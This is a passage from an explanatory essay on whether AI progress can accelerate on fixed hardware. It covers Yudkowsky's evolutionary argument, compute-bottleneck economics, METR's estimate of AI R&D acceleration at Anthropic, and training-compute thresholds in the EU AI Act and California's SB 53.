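Adding agents strengthens the signal if β is below one half and weakens it if β is above. Splitting the compute among 100 agents makes the signal about 2.5 times stronger when β is 0.3, but cuts it to about 40% of its original strength when β is 0.7. The real benefit of adding agents is smaller because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes are not independent.

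Besides voting, agents can divide up work. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs together with proofs that they work. It splits each proof into smaller goals, gives these to different agents and lets them share what they find. Giving one such team more compute was better than starting a second, separate team until the budget reached about 1,200 model calls. For a single agent working step by step, starting again became better after only about 22 calls. Sharing results let the team make good use of far more compute, at least on problems where a computer can check each part.

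Communication between agents is still sparse compared with the connections inside a network. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so if each of the 2.7 million messages in the Navier–Stokes work went to one recipient, at most about 5% of the pairs communicated directly. A large team of agents therefore faces the same wiring problem as a large brain. OpenAI dealt with it much as the cortex does, by dividing the agents into groups and passing only the most useful ideas between them.

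## What do forecasts of AI progress assume about growth on fixed hardware?

Forecasts of an "intelligence explosion" usually assume that AI systems can keep becoming more capable by finding better software for the chips they already have. Such growth is closer to integration than to recruitment, but the two are hard to separate because software that needs half as much computation also lets the same chips run a larger model or twice as many copies. Software and hardware have so far improved together, so nobody has seen how much more capable AI systems can become through better software alone.

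### The argument from human evolution

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted that a machine smarter than people would design still smarter machines. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how strongly such a process would feed itself, and used human evolution as evidence. The argument separates the brain's size from its "algorithms", meaning the way it processes information. It has four steps:

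1. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains. If enlarging an ape's brain were enough to make a human, evolution would have done it much faster, because natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. Most of the difference must therefore lie in the algorithms.
2. Evolution divides energy among the organs so that a little more brings about the same reproductive benefit in each. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do its usual work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking is of little use, the brain should shrink.
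3. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable.
4. The whole change took a fourfold increase in size and not a hundredfold one, so large gains in intelligence do not always require exponentially more hardware.

Economists call the effect in step 3 the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, people may buy so much more light that they spend more on it in total. If the argument is right, integration and recruitment drove each other during human evolution. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI could make large gains by taking over existing computers, without waiting for new kinds of chips. He expected better algorithms to matter more than extra hardware.

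The fourfold figure is a little high, since a human brain is about 3.3 times as heavy as a chimpanzee's. The correction does not weaken the argument, because the smaller ratio is even further below a hundredfold.

Brain size can change fast. In the guppy experiments, two generations of selection produced a 9% difference. A brain that grew by just 1% per generation would triple in about 110 generations, or roughly 3,000 years in humans, so something must have held human brains back. Yudkowsky argues that better algorithms had to come first. But the large-brained guppies also had smaller guts and fewer young, and a human brain uses a lot of energy and makes birth difficult. Growth may have been slow because these constraints eased slowly.

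Brains could also have grown because more energy became available to run them. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that a richer diet let our ancestors manage with a smaller gut and use the saved energy for the brain. A brain can grow for this reason without any improvement in its algorithms, just as people may use more light because electricity has become cheaper. Brains would also grow if thinking became more useful, for example because rivals became cleverer. Step 3 is therefore only one of several explanations.

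The genetic evidence gives it some support. SRGAP2C, the human gene that gives mice more cortical connections and faster learning, arose before most of the growth in brain size, as Yudkowsky's account predicts. But the brain's rounder modern shape appeared after its size had largely stopped increasing. Human brains also have long-distance connections that researchers have not found in chimpanzees, so something besides size probably changed. It is not known whether this change accounts for most of the difference, as step 1 claims.

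Step 4 has a different problem because intelligence has no agreed unit. We know how much larger the brain became, but not whether the gain in ability was large or small for that much extra tissue. Yudkowsky accepts that the fossil record provides very little evidence about what a larger brain would achieve with the same algorithms.

### Language and culture

Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have landed on the Moon, but no human could have done it alone. On a rival view, which Yudkowsky sets out, most of the gap between humans and apes comes from large populations that share knowledge through language and writing. A species can start accumulating knowledge only once, so if this explains most of the gap, we should not expect a larger or better-organised mind to outdo humans by as much as humans outdo apes.

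Some evidence supports this view. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but the children were far better at learning from others. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich points out that European explorers starved in places where local people lived comfortably, although the explorers' brains were no smaller. But the children Herrmann tested were far from fully developed, so we can't tell from their results how an adult without any culture would compare with an adult ape.

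Yudkowsky replies that humans may have achieved only a small part of what sharing knowledge makes possible. People cannot copy a skill directly from one brain to another, while AI systems can copy everything they have learned. The printing press also brought large gains long after speech and writing, which would be odd if a single threshold explained all the gains. But going from no shared knowledge to a little could still matter more than all later improvements in sharing it. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the growth of civilisation alone cannot settle this.

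Culture may also have made a large brain more valuable by giving it more to learn, in which case the two explanations describe one process. But they have different implications for AI. If individual brains explain most of the gap, better algorithms could bring another gain of the same kind. If culture explains most of it, language models have already received much of the benefit by training on human writing, and further gains would depend more on what they discover and share.

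### Sutskever's graph

In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued that the usual way of training language models, by predicting ever more text, would come to an end because there is only one internet. He then showed a graph of brain mass against body mass. Mammals and non-human primates followed lines of similar slope, but hominids followed a steeper one. Sutskever took this as a precedent from human evolution for a different kind of scaling, and suggested that AI researchers might find one too.

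On such a graph the slope is the exponent *b* in

brain mass = constant × (body mass)^*b*

Across mammals, *b* is about 0.7, so a mammal twice as heavy as another usually has a brain about 1.6 times as heavy. If a lineage's body became 1.5 times as heavy while its brain tripled, *b* would be about 2.7.

A steep slope shows that hominids gained a lot of brain for little extra body, which is recruitment by number. The graph contains no measure of ability, so it can't show whether they used each gram of brain better. The hominid line also connects species that lived at different times, while the other lines mostly compare living species. The graph supports Sutskever's modest point that a scaling rule can break, but it doesn't show what AI researchers should scale instead.

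### Software that improves itself

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the case for explosive growth on fixed hardware in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine AI systems that can do all the work of AI research. If these systems improve AI software, they become better researchers and improve it faster. A software intelligence explosion happens if progress keeps accelerating while the amount of hardware stays the same.

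Software improvements get harder to find because researchers tend to find the easiest ones first. But each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If doubling research effort produces 1.2 doublings of efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If it produces only 0.8, each takes longer and progress slows.

Eth and Davidson concluded that the number is probably above 1. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of five to 14 months. The cost of running a model of given ability fell even faster, halving about every 3.6 months from late 2021, though partly because of cheaper chips and lower profit margins. They settled on a halving time of six months for both training and running models, and judged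 that efficiency was growing faster than the research effort behind it.

These estimates come from a period when researchers had more chips every year. They may not hold on fixed hardware, because researchers may need chips to test their ideas, and the ideas they found may work only on large models.

### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers can rarely tell by thinking alone whether an idea will work. They have to train models with and without it, which takes computing power. If the number of chips is fixed, a million brilliant AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

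Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with a standard formula from economics. With equal weights on the two inputs, research output is

(0.5 × *K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + 0.5 × *L*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

*K* is compute for experiments, *L* is research labour by people or AI systems, and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes

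1 / (0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*)

If *K* stays at 1 and *L* starts at 1, output starts at 1. As *L* grows without limit, 0.5/*L* approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.5 = 2, so adding labour can at most double output.

| Research labour (*L*), with compute fixed at 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
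| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

The value of σ has little effect when labour doubles but a large effect when it grows a hundredfold, so early gains from AI assistance are a poor guide to what full automation would bring.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, an intelligence explosion on fixed compute is plausible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires each improvement in algorithms to make the next one so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a human team of constant size. They consider that fairly implausible.

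The estimate of σ is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If compute and labour can replace each other, the firms should have bought far more compute per employee, and they did. A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6% more compute per employee, so σ is 2.58 on this measure.

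They then repeated the analysis, counting experiments instead of operations, because researchers may need experiments close to the size of the leading models. Those models have grown enormously. If the price of an operation halves but a full-size experiment takes four times as many operations, the experiment costs twice as much. Measured this way, experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, yet firms had not replaced them with people. The new estimate of σ was -0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

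The two estimates disagree because they measure compute differently. If small experiments reliably show what will work in large models, total operations are what matters and 2.58 is the better guide, whereas the estimate near zero is better if researchers have to test ideas near full size.

Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and no direct data on research compute. They assumed that research compute was one third of training compute for every firm in every year, which means that the number of full-size experiments a firm could run never changed. A different constant ratio would not affect the estimates, but if the ratio changed over time, both could be wrong, and the one near zero could be badly wrong.

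### Improvements that only work at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found another reason software might need more hardware. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained both at many sizes and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss.

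The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, excluding the part of the loss that no model can avoid, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss of 2.5. The transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale. By contrast, a modern transformer and one without four typical improvements made since 2017 benefited almost equally from extra compute.

An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the largest models of 2023 and could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold. Most of that gain came from the transformer and from Hoffmann's finding that models needed more training text for their size. For a very small model, the gain over a decade might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better chips.

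The extrapolation is long, since the study's largest network had 29 million parameters. Few researchers have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has contributed a great deal since then.

The transformer resembles the better brain algorithms in Yudkowsky's argument, because it made additional hardware more valuable and developers then bought more. But it is evidence against growth on fixed hardware, because a laboratory that had kept its 2012 computers would have missed most of the benefit and might not have noticed that the transformer was much better.

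Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* above 10 adds no capability until *T* grows.

They also offer a more optimistic reading. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to build them. If compute stopped growing, they would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, and AI researchers working on fixed hardware would have good reason to do the same. No existing data can show how well this search would work.

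### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or people. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

- the gain in algorithmic efficiency from extra research effort, which they put at about 1 because both had roughly tripled each year
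- the gain in research effort from one extra point on the index
- the gain in points from better efficiency, which is about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold improvement

The product must exceed 1, so one extra point must raise research effort by at least 15% (1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15). By their account, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart.

Nobody has measured the actual figure, but a rough estimate is possible. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at Anthropic estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive by the end of roughly that period. That works out to a gain of about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. The engineers probably overestimated the gain, which would put the true figure even further below 15%. But 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit was rising, so the figure for the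 latest models may be closer to 15%.

An experiment on automated research gives some reason to doubt that the loop will soon sustain itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but almost none after a few thousand dollars of spending. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly. AI may also become very good at improving algorithms without improving as much at work that is harder to measure, so Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to appear first in areas such as programming and mathematics.

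Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, approaches the question as epidemiologists approach a disease, with a reproduction number:

R = (gain in research productivity × share that reaches the next model) / increase in difficulty

Suppose an improvement makes AI research 10% more productive, nine tenths of this benefit reaches the next model, and further progress becomes 12% harder. R is then 0.09 / 0.12 = 0.75, so the effect fades over successive models. The effect would grow if R were above 1.

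In this model, buying more chips speeds up research without changing R. A laboratory can therefore progress very quickly with an R below 1, and another can pass an R of 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Laboratories can also pass it by learning from one another. If each of two labs has an R of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's, the combined figure is 1.1, and progress becomes self-sustaining, which neither lab could achieve alone. An explosion can also end, because R falls again when the remaining improvements become hard enough to find.

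### Acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on a real company. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8.

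The result depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively judged that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

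Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks this rules out a severe compute bottleneck, because research labour grew faster than before while compute kept to its earlier trend. The table above helps to check this, assuming that σ is 0.5, progress is proportional to research output, and compute follows its old trend. For progress to run at 1.9 times the earlier rate, labour would have to be 19 times what its trend predicts, which is hard to believe. For 1.4 times the earlier rate, it would have to be only 2.3 times the trend. So the main estimate (1.9) counts against a severe bottleneck, but the lower one (1.4) is compatible with it. Davidson also thinks a bottleneck could still appear later.

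*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the premise that only labour sped up. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so if labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for only 55% of the acceleration. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share is below half. Even if AI caused the extra spending on compute, the acceleration did not happen on fixed hardware.

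Anthropic removed from METR's published report most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Outsiders therefore cannot check the part of the assessment most relevant to the question. Even the full report could not show what Anthropic's researchers would achieve on a fixed number of chips, because the company's computing power was growing throughout.

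### Laws that count training compute

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use training compute as a proxy for capability. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

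Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the EU threshold after about 17 trillion tokens of text. Qwen3-4B was trained on 36 trillion tokens but took only about 9 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

If developers make models more capable by adding parameters and training them for longer, the thresholds work as intended. Better algorithms undermine them, because a later model can match an earlier one with less training. The table shows how long it would take before a model trained with under 10^25 operations could match one trained today with 10^26. The annual rates are estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

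| Kind of progress | Gain in efficiency per year | Years until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 5.7 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 2.5 |
| Initial training, older overall estimate | 3 times | 2.1 |
| All improvements to models, highest estimate | 10 times | 1.0 |

If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest gains require scale, small models improve more slowly and the thresholds stay useful longer. A software intelligence explosion would make the thresholds obsolete much sooner. Forethought suggests that governments would then have to monitor companies' research and test the most powerful systems those companies use internally.

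These thresholds don't count computation used after training. A model that reasons for longer, or runs in thousands of copies, has the same training compute as before. Looped models are different because their repeated passes also take place during training and so count towards the total. A company can also run thousands of experiments to find a better design without reaching a threshold, because the thresholds apply to the training of each model separately. If experiments are the bottleneck, limiting research compute would slow progress more directly, and Tadepalli argues that the evidence from Anthropic supports rules of that kind.

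Both laws allow for some of this. The AI Act requires the European Commission to update the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it necessary, and lets it designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. SB 53 requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and calls for annual recommendations on updating its definitions.

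Another option is to regulate the speed of progress itself. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes such a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic crosses it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much to research, and automation plausibly explains the difference. Cotra judged from METR's report that the company had already crossed it, and on November 10, 2026 Anthropic announced that it had, based on what it expected from future models. Such a threshold would still work on fixed hardware, but it is much harder to check than a count of operations. METR had eleven weeks and extensive internal data from one company, though not unrestricted access, and its estimates still ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold.
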